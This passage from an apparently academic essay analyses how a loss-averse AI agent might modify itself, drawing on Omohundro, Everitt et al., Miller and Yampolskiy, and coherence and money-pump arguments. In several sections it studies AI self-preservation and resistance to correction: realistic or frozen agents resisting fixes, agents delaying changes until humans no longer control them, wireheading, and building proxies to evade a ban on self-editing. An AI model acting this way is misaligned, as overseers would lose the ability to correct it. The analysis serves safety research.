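0.5 × 2,100 + 0.5 × 2.5 × (−900) = 1,050 − 1,125 = −75.

A third successor keeps its reference fixed at today's level. It takes both small gambles, and takes the large one only if it has won both and is 400 units ahead. The large gamble is then worth 0.5 × 2,400 + 0.5 × 2.5 × (−600) = 450, which is better than 400. From 100 ahead or 200 behind, it refuses. Its value is

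0.25 × 450 + 0.5 × 100 + 0.25 × 2.5 × (−200) = +37.5.

The agent could also hand over to a simple program that accepts any favourable gamble with a possible loss of 100 units or less.

| Successor | Average change in welfare | Chance of ending below today's level | Value judged from today |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference fixed at today's level | +225 | 3 in 8 | +37.5 |
| Program that takes only the small gambles | +100 | 1 in 4 | +25 |
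| Unchanged agent | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Expected-value maximizer | +600 | 1 in 2 | −75 |

The agent would therefore freeze its reference point, and would pay up to 24 units to do so. No successor can rank higher than one with a frozen reference point, because that successor maximizes exactly the measure the agent uses for the ranking. The agent would also pay up to 30 units to stay as it is rather than be made risk-neutral.

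This is only partly good news for a developer. The agent keeps its loss aversion but replaces its moving reference point with a fixed one, so its successor becomes less cautious as the world improves, as agents with fixed reference points usually do. The successor also has no reason to reverse the change, since no other rule would do better by its own measure.

The outcome also depends a good deal on when the agent first becomes able to edit itself. If this happens just after a disaster, the agent will freeze its reference point at that low level and treat the whole recovery as a gain it can gamble with.

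### When the ranking changes

The frozen successor always comes first or ties for first, but the order of the unchanged agent and the expected-value maximizer is fragile. With n small gambles before the large one, for any n up to five, becoming an expected-value maximizer is worth

−250 + 87.5n.

The agent values becoming risk-neutral at −75 with two small gambles but at +12.5 with three, so with three it would rather change than stay as it is. It would also rather change with only two small gambles if the large one risks less than 700 units for a possible gain of twice that amount.

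If only small independent gambles lie ahead, the risk-neutral successor gains 5,000 units on average over 100 gambles in a row, with about a 1 in 2,300 chance of ending below today's level. Today's agent would value that successor at almost the full 5,000 and would value staying unchanged at zero, because unchanged it would refuse every gamble. It would value the frozen successor more than the risk-neutral one by less than a hundredth of a unit, so it would choose the risk-neutral one if that were even slightly easier to program.

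The agent usually won't know which future it faces. Suppose it expects the original three gambles but thinks there is some chance it will face 100 small ones instead. If that chance is above about 1.5 percent, it prefers becoming risk-neutral to staying as it is. So a developer can't rely on the −75 to keep the agent from becoming risk-neutral. The better protection, though limited, is that the agent has another option it prefers to becoming risk-neutral.

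The agent gains nothing by changing if the frozen successor would make the same choices as the agent does now, which is the case when only one gamble lies ahead.

### Becoming rational and keeping one's goals

In *The Basic AI Drives*, Omohundro (2007) argues that advanced AI systems of almost any design will tend to improve themselves, express their goals as utility functions, and protect those functions from change. He calls these tendencies drives because they will be present unless designers counteract them. His example is a chess-playing robot that would resist being switched off because it could then no longer play chess.

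Two of these drives could seem to conflict in a loss-averse agent. In his *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), Omohundro says that a self-improving system will want to remove its irrationalities if this doesn't take too many resources. Competitors only punish weaknesses they have found, but a system that examines its own code can look for ones that nobody has exploited yet. He thinks this process ends in an agent that maximizes expected utility. But he also says that a system will guard its utility function, because a successor with different goals might work against its present ones. His example is a book-loving agent that comes to want to burn books after a mutation or a suggestion from an arsonist.

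For an agent whose reference point is its current state, both drives lead to the same change. The agent currently values outcomes on a curve centred on today's level of welfare. That curve will move if the agent does nothing, so it protects its present values by fixing the curve in place, which also makes it an expected-utility maximizer. Neither drive requires it to give up its loss weight, because an expected-utility maximizer can be cautious.

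Omohundro gives three exceptional cases in which a system would want to change its utility function. The first is when the function refers to itself, for example by rewarding the system for the time its stored function has the value zero. The second is when storing the function takes up so much memory that deleting unused parts is worthwhile. The third, which he credits to Carl Shulman, is conflict with other agents, where a system may add a taste for retribution to its values and show its opponents the change so that they believe its threats.

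The third exception matters most here, because a trader can extract 10 units from the loss-averse agent by threatening to force the running gamble on it. The threat wouldn't work on an expected-value maximizer, which would welcome the gamble. If the agent faced only such threats in the future, it might prefer to become risk-neutral. But it could do just as well by keeping its loss aversion and becoming an agent that never pays.

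*Rational Agents Have Universal Drives* (2013), Omohundro's later statement of the argument, adds cases in which a system accepts a change because the alternative is worse. A very poor system might take payment to promote a marketer's products, and a defeated military system might give up some of its goals to avoid destruction. In such cases, the baseline for ranking successors has to be what will happen if the agent refuses, which may be much worse than its current situation.

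### Judging the future by present or later preferences

Omohundro's argument assumes that the agent predicts what a successor would do and judges the result by its present goals. Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, work out what happens when either part is missing. At each step, an agent in their model chooses an action in the world and also its own next policy or utility function. It tries to maximize a discounted sum,

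E[u(1) + γu(2) + γ²u(3) + …],

where u(k) is the utility at step k, between 0 and 1, and γ is a discount factor below 1. Their three agents differ in which utility function goes into the sum and which future behaviour they predict.

A *hedonistic* agent scores each future step by the utility function it will have at that step. Everitt and colleagues prove that it is optimal for such an agent to give itself a function that always returns 1. In their example, an AI that plays chess through a text interface finds a bug that lets it type in a new utility function. It gives every outcome the maximum utility, so it has no further reason to win. In the worst case, it then cares only about surviving so that nobody can change the function back.

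An *ignorant* agent uses its present utility function but predicts that it will keep following its present policy however it modifies itself. It is indifferent to self-modification and may damage itself by accident. A *realistic* agent also uses its present utility function but correctly predicts how a modified successor would behave. If it starts with an optimal policy, every policy it later adopts will choose actions that are just as good by the original utility function.

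| Agent | Utility function it uses for the future | Behaviour it predicts | What a loss-averse version would do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | The successor's | Either, with the same result | Lower its reference point |
| Ignorant | Its own present one | Its present plan | See no reason to change or not to change |
| Realistic | Its own present one | The successor's actual choices | Freeze its reference point |

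The last column extends their results to this example. A hedonistic loss-averse agent could lower its reference point by a million units and record a gain of a million, though nobody would be better off. It would also lose its caution, as it would with any very low reference point. A developer should therefore worry about a hedonistic design before worrying about the loss weight.

The theorem about realistic agents assumes that the agent maximizes perfectly and knows how each of its actions would modify it. It also assumes that the agent's utility function and beliefs depend only on what happens in the world, not on modifications as such. The theorem covers only situations the agent actually reaches, so a successor might have bad plans for situations that never arise.

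The model also assumes that a utility function stays the same unless the agent changes it. A current-state reference breaks this assumption, because a rule built in by the developer changes the agent's ranking of outcomes whenever welfare changes. Everitt and colleagues mention a similar case, in which designers build an AI whose utility function changes as it learns what people value. A realistic agent will want to turn itself into one that doesn't learn. The loss-averse agent stops its reference from moving for the same reason.

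An agent that uses running-total scoring, by contrast, would prefer to remain as it is. Its rule scores each change in welfare when it happens. Utility in the model can depend on the whole history, so this rule can stay the same throughout if the scores are bounded. The agent would rank the successors in the table by the sum of those scores, giving itself zero, the frozen successor −112.5 and the expected-value maximizer −300.

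A well-known drawback of realistic agents is that they will resist if their designers try to correct a mistake in the utility function. A frozen loss-averse agent would resist too, and its developers would probably want to correct it, since they gave it a moving reference point on purpose.

### Does rationality require an agent to keep its goals?

Southan, Ward and Semler (2025) argue in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* that instrumental rationality, the requirement to take the means to one's ends, does not require an agent to preserve its goals. Suppose Marian wants to paint a wall blue, which takes two days, and she will lose the goal overnight unless she presses a button. She doesn't press it. She paints on the first day, as her goal requires, and stops on the second. By then she no longer has the goal, so she isn't failing to pursue it. Southan, Ward and Semler conclude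 that she is never instrumentally irrational.

In an online discussion of *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, one critic argued that Marian goes wrong when she decides not to press the button, because she still wants the wall to be blue and chooses something that will prevent it. Southan answers that an agent can use its present goal to look ahead and still treat a later failure as irrelevant if it won't have the goal by then.

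The critic seems right about an agent whose goal is a blue wall, rather than a blue wall for as long as it happens to want one. But the dispute shows that the third step of the method, ranking by present preferences, describes only one kind of agent. If Southan and his co-authors are right, a loss-averse agent makes no mistake by letting its reference point drift, though that doesn't mean it will. Southan says the paper doesn't predict what an AI would do and claims only that abandoning a goal wouldn't be instrumentally irrational.

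Another participant compared two sums that an AI might maximize. If the AI scores every future state by its present values, it protects those values. If it scores each state by the values it will have at that time, it wants to give itself goals that are easy to achieve, which makes it similar to the hedonistic agent and no safer. The participant knew of no satisfactory formal description of an AI that is indifferent to changes in its goals.

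### Tying later preferences to present ones

The closest formal analogue to freezing a reference point comes from work on discounting. In *An AGI with Time-Inconsistent Preferences*, Miller and Yampolskiy (2019) consider an artificial general intelligence (AGI) that divides the value of a reward t days away by 1 + t. On Monday, it compares 16 units on Tuesday with 30 on Wednesday. The first is worth 16/2 = 8 and the second 30/3 = 10, so it prefers to wait. On Tuesday, the 16 units are worth 16 and the 30 are worth 30/2 = 15, so it takes the 16.

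Miller and Yampolskiy extend Omohundro's third exception. An AI may change its values to improve how other agents behave, and an AI with inconsistent preferences can regard its future selves as other agents. It starts with the utility function

Σ U(r_t) / (1 + t),

where r_t is what it consumes t periods from now and U is the utility of consuming it. It can replace this with

Σ U(r_t) / (1 + t + m),

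where m is the number of periods since the change. If the AI makes the change on Monday, then m is 1 on Tuesday, and it again values the two rewards at 8 and 10. It waits, as it wanted to on Monday.

The AI still discounts the future, but from a fixed date. Likewise, the loss-averse agent keeps its loss weight but measures gains and losses from a fixed level. In both cases, the change removes the agent's disagreement with its later selves without altering its present attitude. This is some evidence that the prediction for the loss-averse agent holds beyond the gambles chosen here.

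Miller and Yampolskiy say that an agent cannot, by definition, approve of its own changing preferences. If the agent now wants its later self to choose by later preferences, those preferences are already part of what it wants, and there is no inconsistency. A developer might tell the agent that caution relative to its current position is valuable in itself. If the agent adopts that value, it no longer judges outcomes only by final welfare, and the figure of +37.5 doesn't apply to it. Running-total scoring is one precise way to build in such a value.

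### When the agent chooses its successor carelessly

Real agents don't maximize perfectly. Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020), in *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, drop that assumption from the model of Everitt and colleagues. Their main case is an agent whose choices may fall short of the best available by up to ε in expected discounted utility. A loss of δ from step t onwards counts as only γ^(t−1) × δ at the start. The agent may therefore change itself into a successor that will lose as much as

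ε / γ^(t−1)

by step t, up to the most that any agent could lose, which is 1/(1 − γ). The permitted loss grows exponentially with time. With γ at 0.99 and ε at 0.1, the most that the agent could achieve is 100. Its initial error is a thousandth of that, but after about 690 steps the bound allows it to lose everything.

Mistaken knowledge is less dangerous than imperfect maximization. If an agent maximizes perfectly but its utility function is wrong by up to ε at each step, it loses at most 2ε/(1 − γ), where γ is the discount factor, however long it runs. The losses from wrong beliefs or a wrong discount factor also have limits that don't grow with time. Such an agent keeps choosing well by its slightly mistaken standards and has no reason to make them worse.

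For a loss-averse AI, this suggests that a small mistake in the loss weight matters less than carelessness in choosing a successor. Suppose the agent discounts by 1 percent per step and expects the large gamble 500 steps from now. Accepting that gamble is worth −250 when it arrives but only about −1.6 today, so an agent that tolerates errors of 2 units might adopt a successor that accepts it.

These are worst-case results, and Tětek and colleagues do not claim that every such agent would deteriorate this much. They assume that the agent can modify itself without limit and that no human can correct it. Much of the deterioration also comes from discounting, because at each step the agent may give almost no weight to a distant disaster. Tětek and colleagues show that heavier discounting makes the deterioration faster, which is especially relevant to developers who include discounting only to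 make calculations easier.

### Why the agent might leave itself alone

A naive agent sees no conflict to remove, so it values staying as it is and freezing its reference point equally, at +37.5. But an AI that keeps records of its plans and choices is unlikely to stay naive.

Miller and Yampolskiy list six possible reasons why a foresighted agent might leave its inconsistent preferences in place. One is that it cannot change them, perhaps because its creators have blocked it. The agent may also have an easier way to bind its later self. Miller and Yampolskiy add the unpleasant possibility that it would deliberately make that self less intelligent or less well informed. The later self might then follow old instructions because it could no longer trust its own judgement.

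Two of their other reasons explain why the AI might delay changing itself. It may wait until humans no longer control it, to avoid revealing that it can alter its purposes, or it may have more urgent things to do. Developers therefore can't conclude that an AI's preferences are stable just because it hasn't changed them. The sixth reason is that time passes at different rates for fast-moving observers, so an AI that discounts by elapsed time may lack a reliable clock. Freezing a reference point requires only a record of one level of welfare, not a clock.

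Loss aversion supplies a further reason, because a change can go wrong. Suppose that a successful change is worth 25 units, failure costs 1,000 units of welfare, and p is the chance of failure. The agent proceeds only if

25 × (1 − p) > 2.5 × 1,000 × p,

that is, if p is below 25/2,525, or about 1 percent. Without the extra weight on losses, the limit would be about 2.4 percent. The limit for freezing the reference in the three-gamble example, where success is worth 37.5, is about 1.5 percent.

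Omohundro also expects systems to be careful about changing themselves, since a small error in their goals would affect everything they do afterwards. He expects them to study themselves closely before making any change, which would lower the chance of failure. An AI that can first test the change on a copy of itself may soon bring that chance below 1 percent.

Fear of a botched change can postpone small improvements, but this protection shrinks as the benefit grows. If 100 running gambles lie ahead, a successful change is worth almost 5,000 units, and the agent would attempt it even with a nearly two in three chance of failure.

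In *AI prediction case study 5*, Armstrong, Sotala and Ó hÉigeartaigh make a broader version of this point in reply to Omohundro. An expected-utility maximizer will sacrifice anything its utility function leaves out, so an agent that isn't one yet may decide that becoming one is too dangerous. It could lose some of its values for good without being able to estimate the loss in advance. The danger is greater if the agent doesn't understand itself well. This argument is strong for an AI with many tangled motives but weaker for the agent in these examples, which already has an explicit measure of welfare and only needs to keep one number fixed.

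### If the agent counts its own dispositions

The ranking so far treats preferences only as a means to welfare. But a loss-averse agent might also count its present dispositions among the things it has, as a person might value staying who they are. Suppose it values them at k units, separately from welfare. Giving them up then counts as a loss of 2.5k, so the agent freezes its reference only if 2.5k is below 37.5, which means k is below 15.

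Attachment to its present values discourages the agent from freezing its reference point only if it values the rule that the reference follows the current state, because freezing would then be a loss. If it instead values its present ranking of outcomes, centred on today's level, then the ordinary movement of the reference is the loss, and the attachment gives it one more reason to freeze. The instruction "keep your present values" fits both, and a developer who trained an AI on it might not know which one the AI had learned.

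Attachment to the rule would also make the agent harder to correct. If its developers proposed a change that would raise welfare by 100 units, even by the agent's own measure, it would refuse if k were above 40. If someone changes the rule anyway, the reference for dispositions may move too, so that the agent becomes attached to its new rule and resists changing back. An accidental change could then be as hard to undo as a deliberate one.

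The result may also depend on what the agent expects. If its reference point is the outcome it expects, an AI that has always expected its developers to revise its preferences wouldn't count a revision as a loss. It might even count not being revised as a loss. A developer could use this to make correction easier, but anyone else who can persuade the AI to expect a change could use it too.

The theorem of Everitt and colleagues doesn't cover such agents, because it assumes that utility doesn't depend on modifications. They note that designers could penalize every self-modification, but that this would also discourage harmless changes, such as faster code that behaves the same way. Omohundro doubts that such an aversion would work, because he expects a system that felt revulsion at changing its own code to build a proxy that does the forbidden computation, or to add a new layer of software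 and edit that instead. A loss-averse agent could likewise leave its own reference rule intact and hand later decisions to a program with a fixed reference point. To prevent this, the agent would have to care about how decisions are made, whichever program makes them, and that is much harder to define than a ban on editing one file.

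## Judging whether coherence and repetition push towards expected-value maximization

An AI could stop being loss-averse without choosing to edit its preferences. Many writers on AI safety have argued that any sufficiently capable AI will act like an expected-utility maximizer, because an agent that doesn't will needlessly give up things it values. If this coherence argument also implied that the AI would be risk-neutral, the AI would not keep giving extra weight to losses for long.

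In *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (2017), the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky asks why an AI would care that expected utility is popular with academics. His answer is that an agent whose choices fit no utility function will sometimes do worse than it could have done by its own standards. The philosopher Elliott Thornley, a critic of the argument, sets it out in *There are no coherence theorems* (2023) as two premises and a conclusion:

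1. Unless an agent can be represented as maximizing expected utility, it is liable to pursue dominated strategies, which are worse than some alternative in a way the agent cares about and better in none.
2. Sufficiently advanced AIs will not pursue dominated strategies.
3. So sufficiently advanced AIs will be representable as maximizing expected utility.

### What the axioms ask of a loss-averse agent

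John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that an agent can be represented as maximizing expected utility if and only if its preferences satisfy four axioms. *Completeness* means that, for any two options, the agent prefers one or is indifferent between them. *Transitivity* means that if it likes X at least as much as Y, and Y at least as much as Z, then it likes X at least as much as Z. *Independence* means that if it prefers X to Y, it also prefers a gamble between X and Z to the same gamble with Y in place of X. *Continuity* means that if it prefers X to Y and Y to Z, it will give up Y for a gamble between X and Z if Z is unlikely enough, but will keep Y if Z is likely enough.

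Money-pump arguments link the theorem to exploitation, which the theorem itself does not address. *Money-Pump Arguments* (Gustafsson, 2022) gives the most careful set of them. Gustafsson requires the agent to know in advance every offer it will get, since an agent that loses to someone better informed need not be irrational. His arguments build on each other, so an agent that escapes an early one may escape the rest.

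| Axiom | Other axioms that Gustafsson's argument relies on | Loss-averse agent that breaks it |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | None | One that keeps whichever of two goods it already has |
| Transitivity | Completeness | One with a flattening value curve that trades in a circle |
| Independence | Completeness and transitivity | One that wants a gain of 100 but refuses a free 25 percent chance of it |
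| Continuity | The other three | One that refuses any risk of a certain catastrophe, whatever the gain |

An agent with straight-line values and a fixed reference breaks none of these axioms, so the coherence argument gives it no reason to change.

Gustafsson finds only something close to a money pump in support of continuity. An AI that refuses every risk of a particular catastrophe might give up one unit of welfare to remove a 10 percent risk, and the same amount to remove a one-in-a-billion risk. The AI gets something it wants each time and never suffers a sure loss, though the second trade looks extravagant. The strictest kind of caution, which no ordinary loss weight can produce, therefore faces the weakest of the four arguments.

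Gustafsson also holds the agent's preferences constant throughout each series of offers. An agent whose reference point is its current state ranks its options differently after every trade, so these arguments don't apply to it as they stand. Anyone using them against a moving reference point must first say which of the agent's successive rankings counts.

### Agents that keep what they have

*There are no coherence theorems* reviews the results cited for the first premise and finds that none supports it. Some, like von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem, don't mention dominated strategies. Dutch book arguments do, but they constrain only an agent's beliefs. The complete class theorem comes closest, since it links undominated policies to expected utility, but it assumes that preferences are complete and transitive. Defenders reply that Thornley defines "coherence theorem" too narrowly, and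 that a result can show something about coherence without proving the whole premise. Whether completeness can be defended matters more than which results count as coherence theorems.

An agent can lack a preference between two things without being indifferent. Thornley imagines someone choosing between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album. If she were indifferent, adding a dollar to the egg would make her prefer the egg. If she still has no preference, she has what he calls a preferential gap.

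A loss-averse agent's trades show a similar gap. Suppose it has a loss weight of 2.5 and holds 100 units of welfare in one district, which it could exchange for welfare in another. It wants at least 250 units in return. If it started with welfare in the second district, it would give up at most 40 units for 100 in the first. When the amount in the second district is between 40 and 250 units, it keeps whatever it has, and an extra unit on either side rarely changes its decision. Munro and Sugden likewise note that a person may be unwilling to swap x for y and also unwilling to swap y for x.

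The money pump against gaps starts with an agent that has A and is offered B, with no preference between the two. It may accept. If the trader then offers A−, which is slightly worse than A but still not clearly worse than B, the agent may accept again and end up with something it likes less than A. But its preferences didn't force it to make either trade. Thornley points out that it can avoid the loss by never choosing anything it likes less than an option it has already turned down. He proves that an agent can follow this policy without ever acting against a preference if its strict preferences are transitive and it foresees the offers. He concludes that money pumps give little reason to expect complete preferences, and that Gustafsson's arguments for the other axioms then lose their basis as well.

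The loss-averse agent doesn't need this policy, because it never swaps A for B. John Wentworth, an AI safety researcher, described such agents in *Why Subagents?* (2019). His example is an agent that prefers pepperoni pizza when it has pepperoni and mushroom when it has mushroom. It can't be exploited, but no utility function over toppings describes it. Wentworth showed that if there are finitely many options and no cycles, such an agent behaves like a committee whose members each have a utility function and a veto.

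The loss-averse agent with two districts fits this description exactly. One committee member gives a unit in the first district 2.5 times the weight of a unit in the second, and the other member does the reverse. When both must approve, the committee gives up a unit in either district only for at least 2.5 units in the other. Neither member is loss-averse, so the committee's reluctance to trade comes entirely from their vetoes.

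### Passing up sure gains

Wentworth later withdrew his conclusion. In *Why Not Subagents?* (2023), he credits Nate Soares, another AI safety researcher, with persuading him that an agent with incomplete preferences can do better, even by its original preferences, if it commits itself to more complete ones.

In the committee example, a trader again offers 200 units in the second district for 100 in the first, and then the reverse. Each member vetoes the trade that takes units from the district it favours. But the two trades together are worth +350 to each member, so each would give up its veto if the other did the same. If offers in both directions are equally common, the natural bargain is to count all units equally, which removes the loss aversion.

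Such bargains don't balance if far more offers favour one district, because the other district's member would give up more than it gained. *Why Not Subagents?* proposes making the contract random, so that each member gives up its veto only with some probability. With the right probabilities, the intermediate option comes up as often as before, while the agent more often gets something better in place of something worse. Wentworth presents this as a sketch, not a full proof. The members must agree about which offers are likely and think ahead when they sign the contract, though the basic version has them ignore the future when they trade.

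Soares's *A stylized dialogue on John Wentworth's claims about markets* (2023) separates two standards that people often conflate in coherence arguments. The weaker standard is that an agent cannot be money-pumped, and the stricter one is that it also never passes up a sure gain. Soares concedes that only the stricter standard leads to a utility function, and says he sometimes conflated the two. He still expects very capable AIs to meet the stricter one, because they value the resources they would otherwise miss. Wentworth's character replies that many successful systems, such as markets and bacteria, meet only the weaker one.

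Two decades earlier, in *On money pumps*, Cubitt and Sugden (2001) had also added a requirement to invulnerability to money pumps. They call it maximal opportunism, and, as its name suggests, it concerns taking the opportunities on offer. They found that behaviour can meet both requirements while satisfying none of the standard consistency assumptions. To get choices that follow a single ordering and satisfy the sure-thing principle, a relative of independence, they had to combine maximal opportunism with two further conditions. So even a requirement stronger than invulnerability doesn't lead to expected utility by itself.

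For gambles, an agent can meet Soares's stricter standard and stay cautious. Suppose one agent is offered both of the opposite gambles that the two AIs faced earlier, which together yield 100 units for certain. If it judges each offer separately, it refuses both and passes up a sure gain. If it keeps its reference point fixed at today's level and sees both offers coming, it accepts the pair, but it still values either gamble alone at −25 and refuses it. Taking every sure gain therefore requires the agent to judge related offers together, but not to accept a risk that nothing offsets.

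### Would a capable AI avoid exploitation?

The second premise is plausible because developers will work hard to make AIs competent, and exploitable agents seem incompetent. But some competent institutions have exploitable preferences. As Gustafsson notes, majority voting can produce cyclic preferences even if every voter's preferences are consistent. Company boards still vote by majority despite fierce competition. Presumably nobody has found a way to exploit these cycles for profit, or the benefits of voting outweigh the risk.

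A weakness does not harm an agent until someone finds it, has the right goods to trade and wants to exploit it. Such a person often has easier methods, such as lying about a price or threatening to impose a gamble, which can work even on an agent that satisfies all four axioms. An AI's developers might therefore gain more by teaching it to detect fraud than by removing every inconsistency from its preferences. Checking choices for full consistency also takes computation, and the number of possible situations grows very quickly as the agent describes the world in more detail.

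Consistency may also have a drawback for the agent itself. If it prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, it must drop one of those preferences to build a consistent successor. The successor might then pay to exchange C for A, which the original agent would see as paying for something worse.

These points leave room for a weaker claim. In *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* (2021), Katja Grace argues, against critics who doubt this, that coherence arguments do imply a force towards goal-directed behaviour. Such a force need not be decisive. On this reading, we should expect an AI to become more consistent where its inconsistencies often lead to losses, such as in frequent trades with people who know its habits, and perhaps not elsewhere.

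### Counting changes as part of the outcome

A defender of loss aversion can also reply that the agent was never inconsistent. It may care about changes as well as levels, so that "reaching 1,000 from 900" and "reaching 1,000 from 1,100" are different outcomes. Blow and Crawford (2023) make this point about people in *Meaningful Theorems*. Preferences over gains and losses can be complete and transitive if the outcomes being ranked include changes, so reference dependence "need not be irrational". They write utility as u(q, r), which rises with a person's consumption q and falls with the reference point r.

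This reply works, but the same reasoning can justify almost any behaviour. An agent that pays three fees to trade its way back to the item it started with seems to have circular preferences. But we could also say that it valued each item most at the moment it bought it, in which case it made no mistake. If we can add any detail to the description of an outcome, every possible pattern of behaviour maximizes some utility function. We then can't use the coherence argument to criticise a loss-averse AI or to predict what any AI will do.

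Blow and Crawford prove a version of this for consumers. A reference-dependent model can fit virtually any data unless both sensitivity is constant and an observer can see or model the reference points. Constant sensitivity means that a consumer's ranking of bundles doesn't depend on the exact reference point, as long as the same goods count as gains and the same goods count as losses. With both restrictions, the model makes testable predictions, which Blow and Crawford checked against records of New York cab drivers, using proxies for their targets for hours and earnings. For many drivers, the model predicted better than the standard one, even after an adjustment for its greater flexibility.

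A developer can meet both restrictions by writing the rule for the reference point, so that nobody has to guess it, and by using straight-line values, which have constant sensitivity, instead of curves that flatten. Dropping diminishing sensitivity blocks the money pumps that work on a short-sighted agent, and it also makes the claim that an AI is loss-averse falsifiable.

Defenders of coherence arguments can also restrict what counts as an outcome. Wentworth's *A Simple Toy Coherence Theorem* (2024) considers values over the state of the world at some final time, assuming each action has one definite result. Such a theorem is not trivial, because it excludes values that depend on how the world reached that state. But this exclusion is a further premise, which a developer may deliberately reject. An agent with running-total scoring cares about every fall in welfare along the way as well as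 the final level. The online essay *Decision theory doesn't prove that useful strong AIs will …* notes that a utility function can cover an AI's whole history, including its own actions, and argues that preferences over actions make useful safety properties possible.

If a trader leads an AI from 100 units of everything to 90, the people whose welfare is at stake have lost 10 units of everything, however the AI describes its values. A developer should therefore judge the AI by the welfare it produces, and use the redescription only to answer the charge that loss aversion is irrational in itself.

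### From utility to neutrality about risk

Even if every step so far succeeded, they would show only that the agent maximizes the expectation of some utility function. The four axioms don't determine that function's shape, so it can be steeper for losses, as it is for an agent with a fixed reference point. Expected-value maximization requires the extra premise that each unit of welfare always adds the same amount of utility. No money pump supports that premise, because an agent with a nonlinear utility function can't be pumped either.

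So pressure towards coherence is more likely to remove an agent's moving reference point than its caution. Like self-modification, it pushes the agent towards a single ranking of outcomes, and the agent may reach one by holding its reference point constant while still giving losses extra weight. Repetition is a stronger reason to expect risk neutrality.

### One hundred gambles

Suppose the agent can take the running gamble 100 times, with a separate coin toss each time, and judges the total from today's level. If it wins k times, it ends up with

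200k − 100 × (100 − k) = 300k − 10,000.

It loses overall only if it wins 33 times or fewer, which has a probability of about 0.04 percent. The average total is 5,000 units. The average loss, counting gains as zero, is only about 0.15 units, so the extra weight on losses lowers the package's value by less than a quarter of a unit.

| Number of gambles | Average total | Chance of an overall loss | Value with a loss weight of 2.5 |
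|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 50% | −25 |
| 2 | 100 | 25% | +25 |
| 10 | 500 | 17% | about +444 |
| 100 | 5,000 | 0.04% | about +4,999.8 |

Once the package reaches 100 gambles, a loss-averse agent and an expected-value maximizer value it almost identically. A much larger loss weight would hardly change this. An agent that counted losses 1,000 times as heavily as gains would still value the package at more than 4,800.

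Paul Samuelson's colleague refused one such bet but wanted a hundred, which Samuelson thought was a mistake. In 1963 he proved that if an expected-utility maximizer would refuse a bet at every level of wealth it might reach, it must also refuse any series of those bets. After 99 bets, it would refuse the last one whatever had happened, so it prefers 99 bets to 100. By the same reasoning it prefers 98 to 99, and so on down to none. An agent with an exponential utility function that refuses one running gamble therefore refuses a series of 100.

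The theorem doesn't cover the loss-averse agent with a fixed reference, because that agent refuses the gamble only near its reference. It doesn't cover the current-state agent either, because that agent has no single utility function over final welfare. As with two gambles, the current-state agent likes the package in advance, but repetition changes its behavior only if it can carry out a plan.

Philosophers disagree about whether the agent ought to carry out such a plan. Johanna Thoma, in *Risk Aversion and the Long Run* (2019), argues that, on common assumptions about planning, rational agents are guided by their attitudes to whole courses of action. Theories that allow extra aversion to risk then recommend roughly what expected-utility theory does. Michael Zhao, in *Ignore Risk; Maximize Expected Moral Value*, applies a similar thought to moral choices: all but the most risk-averse people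 would prefer a long series of decisions in which we always chose the highest expected value. On the other side, H. Orri Stefánsson examines the same bet of $200 against $100 in *Is Risk Aversion Irrational?* He finds that the strongest argument against refusing it depends on an assumption that anyone who thinks risk aversion can be rational should doubt. Hayden Wilkinson also defends risk aversion against long-run arguments in *Can Risk Aversion Survive the Long Run?*

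To predict an AI's behavior, we need to check whether its gambles average out. They do here because they are numerous, similar in size, and independent. If one toss settled all 100, the agent would face an even chance of gaining 20,000 or losing 10,000. The expected gain would still be 5,000, but the agent would value the package at 10,000 − 12,500 = −2,500 and refuse it.

Partial dependence is more worrying because the agent may accept the package. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that the gambles share a hidden cause, so that one toss settles them all, and otherwise they are independent. The chance of losing 10,000 units is then about 5 percent. The agent values the package at about +4,250 and accepts. It would accept as long as the chance of a shared cause was below two thirds. Loss aversion therefore gives little protection when many good bets might share a hidden cause and fail together.

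Expecting to take many small gambles can also lead the agent to accept a large one. On its own, an even chance of gaining 20,000 or losing 10,000 is worth −2,500 to the agent. But if it also expects to take 99 running gambles, which gain 4,950 on average, adding the large gamble raises the value of its plan from about 4,950 to about 6,160. With a fixed reference, it would accept an even chance of winning twice what it might lose as long as the possible loss was below about 14,850. The large gamble is as risky as before, but the agent is counting on gains it hasn't yet made, so it expects a loss to leave it less far below the reference.

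### Many copies of one AI

An AI could face 100 gambles at once instead of one after another if its developer ran 100 copies, each facing its own instance of the running gamble. If every copy judges its gamble alone, all of them refuse, and together they forgo an average gain of 5,000 units. If the copies run the same program and face the same kind of choice, each can expect the others to decide as it does. A copy that takes this into account treats its decision as a choice between 100 acceptances and 100 refusals, and it accepts.

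Soares gives a similar example in *A stylized dialogue on John Wentworth's claims about markets*. Alice and Bob will face one of two equally likely deals. In one, Alice gains $1,000,000 and Bob loses $1, and in the other the roles are reversed. Even if they can't trade afterwards, they can agree in advance to accept whichever deal comes, because the agreement makes both much richer on average. Copies of one AI would reach such an agreement especially easily, since they share the same goals and can predict each other well.

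Even without an agreement, one copy's acceptance, perhaps by mistake, can lead all the others to accept if they all measure total welfare from its level before any results arrive. If no other copy accepts, a copy values its own gamble at −25 and refuses. But if it knows that one other copy has accepted, it values the total at −25 if it refuses and +25 if it accepts, so it accepts too. A third copy has even more reason to accept.

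Whether copies of a loss-averse AI accept a gamble that a single copy would refuse depends on how they measure losses. Under an inaction baseline, each copy still refuses, because the other copies' results are the same whether or not it gambles. Under running-total scoring, an AI refuses to repeat the gamble over time, since 100 gambles in separate periods score −2,500. But this scoring doesn't prevent copies from accepting when their results arrive in the same period, because their gains and losses offset each other.

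Copies also make it less plausible that the gambles are independent. If one copy overestimates the chance of success, the others probably do too, and they may all act on the same mistake before anyone sees the first result. Large-scale deployment therefore strengthens the case for accepting each gamble but also makes a shared failure more likely. To limit this risk, a developer could cap the total loss that all copies may risk, since a rule applied to each copy separately would not account for shared failures.

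### Where the pressure would come from

Reflection mainly pushes the agent towards consistency. An agent that thinks about its future may freeze its reference point, and if it expects a long run of independent gambles, it will then act almost like an expected-value maximizer. If it expects one large gamble, it will keep much of its caution even after reflection.

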